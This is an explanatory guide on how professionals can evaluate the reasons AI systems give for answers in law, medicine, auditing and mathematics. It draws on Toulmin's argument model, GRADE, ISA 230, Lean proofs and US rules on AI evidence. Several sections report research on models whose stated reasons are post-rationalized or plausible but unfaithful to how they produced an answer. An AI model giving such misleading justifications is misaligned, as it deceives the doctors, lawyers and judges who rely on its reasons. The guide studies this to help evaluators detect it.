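# How to evaluate the justifications AI systems give in professional fields

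## What a justification is made of and what can be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now answer questions in law, medicine, finance and science, and they usually give reasons for their answers. Most are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text. Many also search a collection of documents before answering and add citations to their answers. A system's justification consists of the reasons it gives for its answer, as the reader sees them. It may be a single clause beginning with "because" or several pages of legal argument citing authorities.

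It is useful for professionals to judge an AI system's justification because they can read it immediately, while they often have no quick way to check the answer itself. A lawyer who asks whether a claim is out of time may have to wait for a court to rule, and a doctor may wait months to see whether a treatment worked.

### Three separate questions

An evaluator can ask whether the answer is right, whether the stated reasons support it, and whether those reasons produced it. Answering yes to one question does not settle the other two.

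In an invented case, a doctor asks an AI system whether a 68-year-old woman with advanced kidney disease may take ibuprofen for knee pain. Her latest blood test puts her kidneys' filtration rate at 24 millilitres a minute, about a quarter of the rate in a healthy young adult. Ibuprofen can harm kidneys in that state, so the right answer is no. Suppose the evaluator also knows what produced each of the replies below, which in practice nobody knows for certain. Each reply passes one test and fails the other two.

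| Invented reply | What produced it | Right answer? | Reasons support it? | Reasons produced it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She should avoid ibuprofen, because she takes vitamin D tablets. | A hint in the doctor's question that the answer was no | Yes | No | No |
| She may take ibuprofen, because her filtration rate is normal, at 95. (The figure is another patient's.) | A hint in the doctor's question that the answer was yes | No | Yes | No |
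| She may take ibuprofen, because it has never upset her stomach. | The note about her stomach in her record | No | No | Yes |

A filtration rate of 95 would be a fair reason to allow the drug if it were the patient's actual rate. A reason can support an answer even if it is false, so the evaluator has to check both whether the reasons are true and whether they support the answer.

The same separation appears in real systems that cite documents. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked for Germany's capital, answers "Berlin" and cites a document containing that fact. The citation is correct, but the model may have answered from its training and then attached the document because it agreed, which the paper calls post-rationalization. The output would look the same either way. The paper also notes the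 opposite mismatch, in which a wrong answer carries a correct citation because the document itself is wrong. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) estimates that roughly one citation in seven is post-rationalized on questions drawn from Wikipedia.

Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasons produced the answer. However, some researchers use "answer faithfulness" to mean that the cited document supports the statement. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. The remark about the patient's stomach would fail by that definition, even though it produced the reply. It therefore helps to check which property a "faithfulness score" measures.

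### The six parts of an argument

Dividing an argument into parts makes it easier to test whether the reasons support the answer. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed the best-known way to do this in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Formal logic divides an argument into premises and a conclusion. According to Verheij's *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (2009), Toulmin thought this suited geometry better than most practical reasoning. He based his own division on the questions a challenger might ask a speaker.

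In Toulmin's example, somebody claims that Harry is a British subject. Asked for support, the speaker replies that Harry was born in Bermuda. This fact is the grounds, which Toulmin at first called "data". The challenger may accept the fact and still ask how it leads to the claim. The answer is the warrant, the rule that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. If the challenger doubts the rule, the speaker points to the nationality statutes, which are its backing. The word "generally" allows for exceptions, so the claim needs a qualifier, and Harry is *presumably* a British subject. The exceptions are the rebuttal. Harry's parents may have been aliens, or he may have become an American.

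Bex and Prakken, in *Toulmin Argumentation Logic*, fit Toulmin's six elements into one sentence pattern: "grounds, so (qualifier) claim, since warrant, on account of backing, except when rebuttal". Toulmin was ambiguous about what a rebuttal does, and they take a rebuttal only to remove the warrant's authority. If we discover that Harry's parents were aliens, we lose our reason for thinking he is British, but he might still qualify by another route. Likewise, an evaluator who finds an exception that an AI system overlooked has shown that the answer lacks support, but not that it is false.

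Now take a sound version of the invented clinical answer: "She should generally avoid ibuprofen, because her filtration rate is 24."

| Part | Content in the clinical answer | Stated? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | This patient should avoid ibuprofen | Yes |
| Grounds | Her filtration rate is 24 millilitres a minute | Yes |
| Qualifier | "Generally" | Yes |
| Warrant | People whose kidneys filter this slowly should not normally take drugs of ibuprofen's type | No |
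| Backing | Clinical guidelines on kidney disease, and the studies behind them | No |
| Rebuttal | Unless, for instance, she is close to death and relief matters more than her kidneys | No |

Short answers often omit backing and rebuttal, but omitting the warrant matters most. *Harnessing Toulmin's theory for zero-shot argument explication* (Gupta, Zuckerman and O'Connor, 2024) describes the warrant as something the argument's author takes for granted and without which the claim does not follow. The paper treats claim, grounds and warrant as core parts of an argument and the other three as optional. A doctor reading the answer above supplies the warrant without noticing. Filling in warrants this way also lets bad arguments through. The reply about vitamin D tablets sounds plausible until someone states the rule it depends on, that people who take vitamin D should avoid ibuprofen, and looks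 for its backing.

It is unclear whether readers can reliably identify the unstated rule, or warrant, behind an argument. The argumentation theorists van Eemeren, Grootendorst and Kruiger objected in 1984 that grounds and warrant are often hard to tell apart in practice. *Toulmin's Warrants* (Hitchcock, 2002) reports a test on 50 arguments sampled at random from scholarly books in a university library, in which Hitchcock had no difficulty with 49. The result shows that a trained reader can draw the distinction, but Hitchcock was the only judge and supports Toulmin's scheme, so it does not show that two readers would write down the same warrant.

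Hitchcock expects people to differ over the unstated rule behind an argument. Consider the argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. The rule behind it might cover only marijuana, anything no more dangerous than alcohol, or anything no more dangerous than some legal thing. Hitchcock thinks the useful question is whether any of these is an established rule, and that it is a mistake to ask which one the argument "really" assumes. This makes it easier to judge AI systems, because the evaluator can look for an established rule that would support the inference without guessing how the system reached its conclusion.

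The division also makes disagreement more specific. Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *GroundWork*, on a system for building arguments from documents, that a reader may accept the evidence but question the warrant, or narrow the claim without rejecting all of it. Their trial with four professionals also showed a limit, because the participants separated the role of a piece of evidence from its standing, which depended on factors such as authority and recency. Toulmin's layout shows where the backing belongs, but by his own account, what counts as adequate backing varies from field to field.

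### Discovery and justification

The way someone reaches a conclusion may have little in common with the way they defend it. Philosophers of science call these the context of discovery and the context of justification, terms often associated with Hans Reichenbach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, the distinction set the limits of philosophy of science for much of the twentieth century. Karl Popper held that how a new idea occurs to someone might interest a psychologist but is irrelevant to whether the idea stands up to testing. Later philosophers objected that discovery is itself a reasoning process that can be analysed, and interest in it revived in the 1970s.

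Legal theory has a parallel debate. Silveira (2014), in *Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions*, traces its prominence to Richard Wasserstrom, who used the distinction between discovery and justification in 1961 to explain how two schools of jurists were addressing different questions. The American Realists had studied how judges actually reach decisions, and the Formalists how judges defend them. Neil MacCormick agreed that what prompts a judge to favour one side has no bearing on whether good reasons favour that side. Joseph Raz went further, holding that what matters is that an action conforms to the reasons for it, even if the person arrived at it by chance.

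Others do not separate discovery from justification so sharply. Bruce Anderson, who studied judges' own descriptions of their work, regards discovery as deliberate and analysable, and thinks a full statement of a decision should include the alternatives the judge considered. Silveira thinks much of the disagreement comes from imprecise terms, and he distinguishes between reasons, acts and processes in both discovery and justification. He also warns lawyers against confusing truth with justification. Someone who decides by a coin toss that it is raining may be correct, but has no justification for the belief. To extend the example, if the same person then looks out of the window and sees rain, the belief has a good justification, even though it was first formed by a coin toss.

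Two papers apply a similar distinction to AI in law. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) distinguishes an explanation, which identifies the factors that led to a decision, from a justification, which also shows why the decision is right. *Justifiable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes that lawyers require justifiable output instead of explainable systems. That seems reasonable for a single answer that a competent reader can check completely. If the statute exists, the system has described it correctly, and the conclusion follows, it hardly matters how the system produced the argument. The proposal is weaker when the reader uses the stated reason to judge the system itself, for example whether it would treat the next client the same way, or whether something improper, such as the client's nationality, changed the result.

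### Plausible and faithful explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws a related distinction between plausible explanations, which convince people, and faithful ones, which accurately reflect the process behind the model's output. In the paper's example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because the judge relies on it and has no reason to suspect it.

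Plausibility also differs from support because it depends on who is reading. The vitamin D reply might convince the patient but would not convince a pharmacist, even though the quality of the reason is the same for both.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could see whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people perform better without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of the input, supposedly to show what mattered. It highlights random meaningful words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the output when the highlights looked sensible and would make better decisions, although the highlights reveal nothing about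 how the model reached its output.

They also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies, and they ask for faithfulness to be rated by degree rather than as all or nothing. The degree is hard to measure because researchers have only indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that conclusions can vary across tasks and models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the existing tests do not suit the explanations that models write about themselves. Even so, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that such explanations helped other models predict how the explained model would behave, and that for the best-performing models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

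### Entailment, rubrics and language-model judges

A text entails a claim when anyone who accepts the text must accept the claim. Suppose a guideline says that patients with a filtration rate below 30 should not take ibuprofen. It entails that a patient with a rate of 24 should not take ibuprofen. A sentence advising doctors to monitor kidney patients who take ibuprofen does not entail this, although it deals with the same drug and disease. Wallat and colleagues note that researchers usually check citations for entailment with software that estimates whether one text implies another. A claim that passes this check counts as supported, but it may still be false if the guideline is wrong.

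Entailment is a suitable test for the step from a source to the claim that cites it, but it is too strict for other steps in an argument. Harry's birth in Bermuda does not entail that he is a British subject, and Toulmin acknowledges this by adding "presumably" to the conclusion. An evaluator who required grounds to entail their conclusion would reject most honest professional reasoning.

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, usually written by experts, that a grader uses to mark an answer. A rubric for the ibuprofen question might give 5 points for advising against the drug, 3 for naming her kidney function as the reason and 2 for suggesting another painkiller. A reply that gives the right advice and a suitable alternative, but gives the vitamin D tablets as the reason, scores 7 out of 10. Someone who sees only that fairly high score can't tell that the justification is worthless.

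The grader may be a person or a language-model judge, which is a language model that grades or checks an AI system's output. A language-model judge can apply a rubric or test for entailment, but it makes mistakes in both tasks.

### Measuring a checker against experts

Suppose experts compare 100 claims with their sources and find 20 unsupported. A human or software checker then reviews the same claims.

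| | Checker flags the claim | Checker passes the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: unsupported | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Experts: supported | 8 | 72 | 80 |

Sensitivity is the share of unsupported claims that the checker flags, here 16 of 20, or 80 per cent. The checker wrongly passes the other 4 as supported, which gives a false entailment rate of 20 per cent. Specificity is the share of supported claims that the checker correctly passes, here 72 of 80, or 90 per cent. Some studies treat supported claims as the ones to detect, which swaps the sensitivity and specificity figures.

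Readers can't judge how far to trust a particular flag from these two figures alone, because that also depends on how common unsupported claims are. If the same checker reviews 1,000 claims, 50 of them unsupported, it catches 40 of the 50 and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 supported claims. Fewer than a third of its 135 flags are therefore right.

Raw agreement can mislead as well. A useless checker that passed every claim would agree with the experts on 80 of the original 100. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

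κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the table, the checker and the experts agree on 88 of the 100 claims, so observed agreement is 0.88. The checker flags 24 per cent of claims and the experts flag 20 per cent. If each marked claims at random at those rates, they would agree on "unsupported" with probability 0.24 × 0.20 = 0.048 and on "supported" with probability 0.76 × 0.80 = 0.608, so expected agreement by chance is 0.656. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656), or about 0.65. The checker that passes everything gets 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. A high kappa does not prove that the graders are right, since two people with the same misconception will agree very well.

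### The order of the checks

An evaluator first settles which standard the profession applies, because that determines what counts as backing. The next step is to check the sources. A reference to a nonexistent document is relatively easy to spot and can end the inquiry early. If the document exists, it still has to support the claim that cites it. Software or a busy colleague will often check the sources, so the evaluator needs to know how many unsupported claims each tends to miss.

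After confirming the grounds, the evaluator writes out the missing warrant and checks whether the conclusion follows. The evaluator can then judge whether the qualifiers and any stated confidence match the strength of the argument. An expert rubric can combine these judgements into a grade. Faithfulness comes last because the evaluator cannot determine it from the text alone and has to experiment on the system that wrote the justification.

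## Whether the standard should differ between law, medicine, auditing and mathematics

A doctor has good reason to prescribe a drug that helped most patients in a well-run trial, but a formula that held for most of the numbers anyone tried is still unproven. An AI system may answer medical and mathematical questions in the same confident prose, so an evaluator has to decide whether to hold both answers to the same standard.

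### Force and criteria

Toulmin bases his answer on two parts of the meaning of words such as "possible", "presumably" and "must": their force and their criteria. A word's force is its practical effect on what people may or must do once they accept a claim that uses it. Its criteria are the reasons that entitle someone to use it. Pineau (2013), in *Toulmin's Field-dependency Thesis and the Threat of Relativism*, quotes Toulmin's conclusion that the standards for criticising arguments depend on the field, "while all our terms of assessment are field-invariant in their force".

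Bermejo-Luque (2004) writes in *Toulmin's Model of Argument and the Question of Relativism* that calling something "possible" means, in every field, that it is worth considering. Verheij repeats Toulmin's example of the claim that Dwight Eisenhower, then President of the United States, will play tennis for his country in the Davis Cup. A mathematician would count this as possible because it involves no contradiction, but the team's selectors would not consider him because they want a top-level player.

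"Presumably" works the same way. Anyone who accepts that Harry is presumably a British subject may rely on it until someone produces an exception. A lawyer justifies the word by citing a nationality statute. A doctor who says that a rash is presumably an allergy needs to know how often such rashes turn out to be allergic.

Verheij also sets out three of Toulmin's rules that look alike: a whale will be a mammal, a Bermudan will be a Briton, and a Saudi Arabian will be a Muslim. Toulmin backed the first with a zoological classification, the second with statutes and the third with statistics on religion, and each needs its own test. Finding one Saudi Arabian Christian doesn't undermine the third rule, because the statistics allow exceptions. Since statutes determine Bermudans' nationality, the second rule would stand even if every Bermudan in a survey claimed to be American.

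Toulmin preferred the law courts to geometry as a model for argument. He wanted to show that people have different standards for whole arguments, but Verheij notes that the Eisenhower example shows only that they have different standards for what is possible. The three rules come closer to supporting Toulmin's claim.

### Objections to field-dependence

Toulmin never settled what a field is. Pineau finds that he first grouped arguments by the "logical type" of their grounds and conclusions but never clearly defined that term, which *Toulmin's Logical Types* also notes. Elsewhere he grouped them by discipline, or by the sort of problem they address. Godden (2009), in *The Epistemic Utility of Toulmin's Argument Fields*, lists five later accounts, which define a field as a subject matter, a community of arguers, a domain of discourse, a social or psychological category, or a practice for solving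 problems.

These accounts can give different answers in ordinary professional cases. A court decides whether a surgeon was negligent, but most of the evidence is medical. According to *Purpose, Argument Fields, And Theoretical Justification* (2006), David Zarefsky concluded as early as 1982 that the theory of fields had only limited value.

Martínez García replies that Toulmin used "field" to make critics attend to criteria that vary, and never meant it as a technical tool for analysing arguments. This use of the word is good enough where courts, licensing bodies or written standards mark a profession's boundaries, but it does not help in the surgeon's case. For difficult cases, G. Thomas Goodnight proposed adding a "legitimation inference", which Hitchcock and Verheij (2006), in their *Introduction* to a volume of essays on Toulmin, describe as a justification for the choice of field. In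 the surgeon's case, the arguer would explain why medical evidence settles what a competent surgeon does, and why legal authority settles whether falling short creates liability.

A field's own standards may also be bad. Godden asks whether it is enough to say that an astrologer's prophecies rest on astrologically good arguments. If every standard belongs to some field, a critic of astrology can only say that the astrologer's argument fails by another field's standards. Godden and Pineau both conclude that Toulmin's thesis leads to this kind of relativism.

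A justification can meet the standard of a respected profession and still be wrong. In the 1980s many cardiologists gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, on the accepted reasoning that such heartbeats often came before sudden death. In 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that patients taking either of two of these drugs died more often than patients taking a placebo. Toulmin expected standards to change, and according to Verheij he counted a better method of arguing as an advance in the field. But people can call a new method better only if they have some measure other than the old standard.

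Bermejo-Luque denies that fields supply standards. On her account, they supply statements that their members accept as true. Her example is the medical claim that inherited mutations in a particular gene are associated with a form of high blood pressure in the lungs. People without medical training will find this hard to check because they lack information, but they don't need a special kind of logic. Anyone willing to learn enough can follow the evidence that convinced the physicians.

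Godden likes much of this approach but doubts that force stays constant across fields. If engineers call a machine impossible on practical grounds, theoretical physicists can still consider it. Similarly, Kant argued that space could not depart from Euclid's geometry, but physicists rightly refused to rule out that it did. One could answer that the engineers only meant "practically impossible", which has the same force for everybody. Godden replies that it then has the same criteria for everybody too, so nothing varies by field.

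This reply is more useful than damaging to an evaluator, because it implies that the criteria depend on the type of claim, whoever makes it. A hospital's lawyer who writes that a treatment was medically unsafe needs to cite medical evidence, and a doctor who writes that a patient has no legal right to refuse treatment needs to cite legal authority.

Godden would drop fields and judge warrants by their reliability, meaning how dependably they lead from true grounds to true conclusions. The purpose of the argument would determine how much reliability is enough. A geologist analysing a stone, for instance, can accept a larger margin of error than a gemologist. James Freeman, whose essay Hitchcock and Verheij also summarise, keeps more of Toulmin's approach. He sorts warrants by how people come to know they are reliable, whether through reasoning alone, observation, the rules of an institution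 or a judgement of value. Hitchcock and Verheij remark that, judging by an address Toulmin gave in 2005, his defenders were trying to save him from his own views.

Freeman's classification fits the professions fairly well. Mathematicians establish their warrants by reasoning, and lawyers mostly by consulting what an institution has laid down. Doctors rely on observation to say what a drug does, but recommending it also requires a value judgement.

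### Legal authority and IRAC

Law students in the United States learn to set out an analysis as issue, rule, application and conclusion (IRAC). An example from Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* fits this scheme. A prosecutor asserts that a man named Wilkinson has committed a driving offence, and two policemen are ready to testify that they timed him at 45 miles an hour in a built-up area. The issue is whether he broke the Road Traffic Acts. The rule is that driving faster than 30 miles an hour in a built-up area is an offence. To apply it, the prosecutor has to show that the road counted as a built-up area and that the policemen timed him accurately. If the prosecutor shows both, the conclusion is that Wilkinson committed the offence.

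In Toulmin's terms, the rule is the warrant and the Acts are its backing. The application must also address any fact that exempts the case from the rule, such as that Wilkinson was driving an ambulance to an emergency.

Legal backing has to bind the court that will decide the case and be in force at the relevant date. A decision of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit binds federal trial judges in California but is at most persuasive for trial judges in New York. *Roe v. Wade* was authority for a constitutional right to abortion from 1973 until the US Supreme Court overruled it in 2022.

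Within a decision, only the majority's ruling binds later courts. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the Supreme Court upheld racial segregation on trains, and Justice Harlan wrote a dissent that lawyers still quote. Anyone who cited his words as the law in 1900 would have quoted a real case accurately but stated the opposite of the rule. An evaluator who only checks that a cited case contains the quoted sentence will miss this kind of error.

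Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer who knows of a controlling decision directly against the client must disclose it to the court if the other side has not. A legal argument that leaves out such a decision is defective even if everything in it is true.

### Certainty and strength in medicine

Many panels that write clinical guidelines use the GRADE system (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). They rate how certain the evidence is separately from how strongly they recommend the treatment.

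The panel rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. The panel lowers the rating if the studies have serious flaws, conflicting results or overly imprecise estimates, if they concern different patients or treatments from those in question, or if unfavourable studies have probably gone unpublished. It may raise the rating of observational evidence, for example when the effect is very large.

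A recommendation is either strong or weak (some panels say "conditional" instead of "weak"). The choice depends partly on certainty, but also on the balance of benefits and harms, the cost, and how much patients differ in what they want.

High-certainty evidence does not guarantee a strong recommendation. In a 2008 *BMJ* article, members of the working group discussed patients who have had a first blood clot in a deep vein with no obvious cause. Good trials showed that staying on the anti-clotting drug warfarin prevents further clots. But warfarin also causes bleeding and inconvenience, which patients weigh differently, so the members advised panels to recommend it only weakly. Conversely, a panel may strongly recommend reversing warfarin's effect in a patient who is bleeding into the brain, even on low-certainty evidence, because the patient may otherwise die.

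An AI system that "strongly recommends" a treatment "because the evidence is strong" has left out part of the argument. It still has to compare the patient with the people in the trials, weigh the harms against the benefits, and consider what the patient would prefer.

Doctors also expect the justification for a diagnosis to address the main alternatives. Suppose an AI system infers a heart attack from crushing chest pain and an abnormal heart tracing, and recommends a drug to dissolve the clot. A tear in the wall of the aorta can produce the same signs, and in that case the drug could kill the patient. Even if the diagnosis is right, the justification is inadequate unless it explains why a tear is unlikely. In court, an opponent will usually raise an alternative that a lawyer leaves out, but a patient has nobody in that role.

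### The audit file

Auditors examine an organisation's accounts and report whether they present its finances fairly. International Standard on Auditing 230 (ISA 230) requires them to document their work in a file. An experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit should be able to understand from the file what work the team did, what evidence it obtained, and what conclusions and significant judgements it reached. The file must identify the items the team tested, who did and reviewed the work, and when. If the team found information that conflicts with its final conclusion on a significant matter, the file must show how it dealt with the conflict. Auditors may explain the file orally, but an oral explanation alone is not adequate support.

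Suppose an auditor writes that a company's stock of spare parts is worth £4 million "because we counted a sample". That might satisfy the company's managers, but an outsider needs to know which shelves the audit team counted and how it chose them, where the prices came from, what discrepancies it found, and why it judged them too small to matter.

ISA 230 covers how auditors document their work, while other standards cover how much evidence is enough, so a well-documented audit can still rest on too few tests. ISA 230 is unusual, however, in how closely it ties the reasons to the work behind them. The file has to describe what the team actually did, and according to the standard's guidance, documentation written afterwards is likely to be less accurate than documentation written at the time. A language model that writes up the reasons for accepting a figure afterwards produces this kind of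 document. An auditor who uses an AI system would do better to keep the question, the documents supplied, the original output and the version of the system.

### Proof and Lean

Mathematicians care much less about how a result was found, as long as it has a proof in which each step follows from accepted axioms or earlier theorems. Entailment is the right test here, although it is too strict for most professional arguments.

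In mathematics, examples cannot replace a proof, however many there are. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, up to any limit you choose above 1, at least half of the whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. This is true for every limit from 2 to 906,150,256 and fails at the next one, although a doctor would be very satisfied with a treatment that had such a record.

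Software can now check mathematical proofs. Lean is a programming language in which someone writes out a theorem and its proof in enough detail for a small core program to test every step. If Lean accepts the proof, a human reader no longer has to search it for gaps. Someone still has to confirm that the proof does not rely on an extra assumption, and that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the manuscript, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

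On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its unreleased models and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many, but not all, came with Lean proofs. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI said the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

An evaluator should treat the manuscripts differently even though the same model wrote them all. If a manuscript includes a Lean proof, the evaluator mainly has to compare the formal statement with the claimed theorem, which may take an expert much less time than reading the whole argument. Without a Lean proof, a mathematician has to check every step. Few legal or medical arguments allow a similar shortcut, because no program can confirm that a precedent fits the facts or that a patient resembles the people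 in a trial.

### Official rules on the basis of AI output

US officials have addressed the reasons behind software's output in medicine and the courts. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Congress excluded some decision-support software from that category in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains.

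Software must meet four criteria to qualify for the exclusion. According to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, the fourth is that its makers must intend it to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software to diagnose or treat a patient. Software that fails this criterion is still lawful, but the FDA may regulate it as a device.

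The FDA issued new guidance on these criteria on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with another version on 29 January. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the agency recommends that, for the fourth criterion, developers state the intended use, the patients it covers and the inputs it needs, and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The National Law Review adds that developers should explain the limitations and give patient-specific information.

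Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* reports that the FDA now more explicitly allows software to give a single recommendation. That makes the criterion more important, because a doctor who sees only one option has no alternatives to compare it with.

According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA holds that professionals may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation if the decision is time-critical, but it has not defined "time-critical". Covington also notes that the guidance does not address AI or tools for patients. The word "basis" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the medical reasons for a recommendation or the way the software arrived at it.

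Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, US federal judges test whether an expert witness's opinion is reliable before a jury hears it. But a party might avoid this test by offering a machine's output without an expert witness. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* cites the rule-makers' example of a malpractice case in which an AI diagnostic report concludes that a physician missed a diagnosis. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same test to such output. The party offering it would have to show that it helps the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case.

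The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised the proposal in May after public comment. Under the new draft, the party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to call an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The draft note suggests that judges consider whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators have tested it, and whether others can reproduce or audit its output. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown the method is reliable. An expert may overcome this by explaining how the system was trained and presenting evidence such as validation studies that show a low error rate.

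Commentators disagreed about whether courts need the rule. Some thought there was no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The National Law Review reports complaints that the original wording might cover routine evidence such as location data, and that the cost of experts would favour wealthy litigants.

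The rule had no legal force in late 2026. In May the committee decided not to seek another round of comment yet, and according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years. On 15 October the committee heard from panels of experts who, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project. Ontario was further along. Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026) reported that the province's committee expected to have the text of its own rules in November.

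An AI system could meet either the FDA's criterion or Rule 707 and fail the other. A program that supports its diagnosis with clear reasons and sound guidelines might satisfy the FDA's criterion but fail under Rule 707 if nobody had measured its error rate. Validation studies might be enough for a program that reads scans accurately to pass Rule 707, even if it fails the FDA's criterion because it gives no intelligible reasons. The difference makes sense because a doctor can weigh the reasons for one patient, whereas jurors often lack the knowledge to do so and lawyers can't cross-examine a program.

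Neither rule covers legal arguments that lawyers write with AI. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already makes lawyers responsible for what they file. Baker Botts reports that the papers for a committee meeting on 21 October advised against adding a special certification for AI. Rules on credit refusals and automated decisions serve another reader, the person the decision affects.

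### One sentence in two professions

AI systems often give advice in the form "X is recommended because Y". For example, a system might tell a lawyer, "Refusing to pay the cancellation fee is recommended because a court refused to enforce a similar fee," or tell a doctor, "Drug A is recommended because a trial found that it prevents strokes." In both sentences, "recommended" means that the reader should take the advice unless there is good reason not to. An evaluator can take one of three positions, each with different requirements for accepting the word.

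Some would apply one standard to every field. If that standard is formal logic, both sentences fail, because neither reason entails the advice. Godden's test of reliability is more realistic. Under that test, the evaluator would ask how often patients like this one benefit from Drug A, and how often courts follow decisions like the one about the fee.

Judging a justification by its track record suits medicine better than law. A supreme court decision from last week has no track record, yet it binds every court below. Reliability could still count in its favor, because such decisions generally predict what lower courts will do. But a lawyer who cites the decision is also claiming that the judge *ought* to follow it, and a prediction does not establish that.

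Others would keep the standards separate. A lawyer would check the court, the date, the majority's ruling and the facts, and a doctor would check the certainty of the evidence, the harms and the alternatives. These checks catch mistakes that a general test would miss, such as reliance on a dissent. Separate standards also fit the finding that AI systems fail differently in mathematical and clinical reasoning, and the practice of writing rubrics with categories for each field. But strictly separate standards would have given an outsider no grounds to object to the heart drugs of the 1980s, and they offer no way to divide the work in the surgeon's case.

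A third position is to ask the same questions in every profession but let each one set the criteria for answering them. Bex and Prakken support this formally with a single pattern of argument, in which the backing may be observed regularities in a factual dispute and the terms and enactment dates of statutes in a legal one. They propose the pattern as a standard for arguments that language models write. It defines a well-formed argument and a legitimate attack on one, but does not specify how good the backing must be.

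| Common question | Cancellation fee | Drug A |
|---|---|---|
| Are the grounds true? | The majority did refuse to enforce the fee | The trial did find fewer strokes |
| What rule connects them to the advice? | Courts here do not enforce fees of this kind | Patients like this one benefit from the drug |
| What backs the rule? | Binding authority, in force at the relevant date | All the relevant trials, with a rating for certainty |
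| What could defeat it? | A later statute, or a difference between the contracts | A high risk of bleeding, or a different diagnosis |
| Why take this course and not another? | The client stands to save more than a dispute would cost | The patient values the benefit more than the harm |

It is best to start with the common questions, because they show what an answer has left out and still allow for a binding precedent and a clinical trial to work differently. An outsider can also use them to challenge a profession's criteria by asking what backs those criteria. The questioning has to stop somewhere because, as Toulmin accepted, argument could hardly begin unless people took some warrants for granted provisionally. It should resume when new evidence gives a reason, as the 1989 trial did.

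The last row of the table also suggests that lawyers could learn from medicine to separate how certain the law is from how strongly a client should act on it. Lawyers have no widely used equivalent of GRADE, and advice about a dispute can easily conflate the two. For example, a client with an excellent case against a £50 fee may still do better to pay it.

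## Checking that sources exist and support the claims

After learning what counts as backing in a profession, an evaluator should check the sources the AI system cites. The first step is to identify which claims need a source.

Suppose the doctor from the earlier example gets this invented answer about the 68-year-old patient: "She should avoid ibuprofen, because her filtration rate is 24. The guideline advises against it below 30 and recommends paracetamol, which is safe with her other medicines."

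### Splitting the answer into claims

The first sentence contains a fact, which the doctor can check in the patient's record, and a conclusion. No source has to state the conclusion, because it is meant to follow from the filtration rate and the guideline. The evaluator tests that step later. The second sentence contains three claims: that the guideline advises against ibuprofen at low filtration rates, that it recommends paracetamol, and that paracetamol is safe with this patient's other medicines. The third claim probably needs another source, since a guideline on kidney disease is unlikely to cover her combination of drugs.

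An evaluator can check the second sentence as a whole or as three separate claims. Whole sentences are easier to use because software divides a text into sentences the same way every time, while two people may disagree about how many claims a sentence contains. But one unsupported detail then makes the whole sentence count as unsupported. If the guideline supports the first two claims but doesn't address the third, the sentence scores zero out of one, while the separate claims score two out of three. A percentage of supported claims is therefore hard to interpret unless its author states whether they counted sentences or separate claims.

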